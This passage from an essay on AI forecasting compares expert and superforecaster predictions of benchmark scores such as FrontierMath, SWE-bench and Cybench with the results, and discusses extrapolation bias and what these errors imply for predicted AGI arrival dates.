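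On FrontierMath, even a forecaster who used the right scale had to decide whether a large jump was part of the trend or a one-time gain. The odds of a correct answer doubled about five times between the 2% that forecasters first saw and the 40.7% at the end of 2025. Nine more months at that rate would have brought the score to about 90%, close to the 94% that AI actually reached in September 2026. But more than half of those doublings came from o3's jump to 24%. From there, the odds only slightly more than doubled in 2025, and extending that slower rate gives 55% for September 2026.

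Extrapolating from the steep middle of a curve can also lead forecasters to overestimate progress. Some forecasters expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to approach the ceiling of around 90%, arguing that scores usually rise fast once a benchmark is well underway. Progress was slower, and the median forecast was seven points too high. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low, partly because some respondents expected companies to avoid scrutiny by not publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

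Another possible cause is that progress really accelerated. Todd admits he gave this too little weight, and Kokotajlo and colleagues found in April 2026 that AI coding had advanced faster than they expected over the previous few months. METR's assessment also suggests that Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025. If the growth rate rises, even someone who correctly projects the old rate will forecast too low. But acceleration after October 2025 can't explain why forecasters in 2022 underestimated results that AI had achieved by July 2025.

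The bias explains the forecasting error least well in mathematics, where the error was largest. When the researchers gave their median of 2054, AI had not solved any famous open problems, so there was no trend to extend, whether as a straight line or a curve. Forecasters had to judge whether getting better at hard problems with known answers would lead to solving problems that nobody had solved. Todd thought the gap between these two abilities might be larger than it turned out to be.

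In the same tournament, these experts and superforecasters were too optimistic about clean energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide would be removed directly from the air were 32 and 60 times too high. These errors are weak evidence against the bias, because it concerns how people extrapolate existing growth, and these industries had hardly begun to grow. But the errors show that forecasters can't correct for past misses just by assuming that technology will always arrive earlier than predicted.

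### From next year's benchmarks to arrival dates

There is little sign so far that the people who forecast last year's benchmarks best also have the best arrival dates. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 settled questions with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. That comparison covered risk, not arrival dates, and most participants had similar scores, which would make a connection hard to detect. The AI Digest survey also found no clear difference in accuracy between people with early dates and people with late ones.

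Forecasters can agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ less about how fast scores will rise than about how much we can infer about real work from a high score. Another year of scores that match both their forecasts would not resolve their disagreement. Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support this, though revenue was an exception, growing faster than either group expected.

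Near-term questions also reward different skills. In the tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Neither rule can be used to decide which level of ability would count as AGI.

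There is no simple way to use past forecasting errors to correct the predicted arrival date. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to take until 2030 to reach the high nineties, but they came close in 13 months, at least four times as fast as he had forecast. Speeding up the expert panel's 2050 median for AGI by the same factor would bring it to the early 2030s. But the panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform professionals in every desk job, and the forecasts that AI would have little effect on employment by now were correct. Applying the FrontierMath error to that definition assumes that AI is outpacing forecasts by as much in job skills as in math.

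Kokotajlo makes this kind of correction with AI 2027. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. This is more defensible than scaling from one benchmark, because the scenario covers many measures and describes the path to that milestone. It still assumes that the scenario has the remaining steps right and that the average pace so far is a good predictor of the pace of the most important ones.

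Forecasters also learn from their errors. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but those on the panel now expect AI to reach the eight-hour time horizon two years earlier than the experts do. Anyone who moves the superforecasters' dates earlier because of their 2022 record might be correcting for a mistake the superforecasters have already fixed.

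The same uncertainty applies when AI makes the forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unknown how much of that skill carries over to other kinds of question.

The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, when it resolves a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Lifland and colleagues forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which can be tested much sooner unless there is a deliberate slowdown before then.
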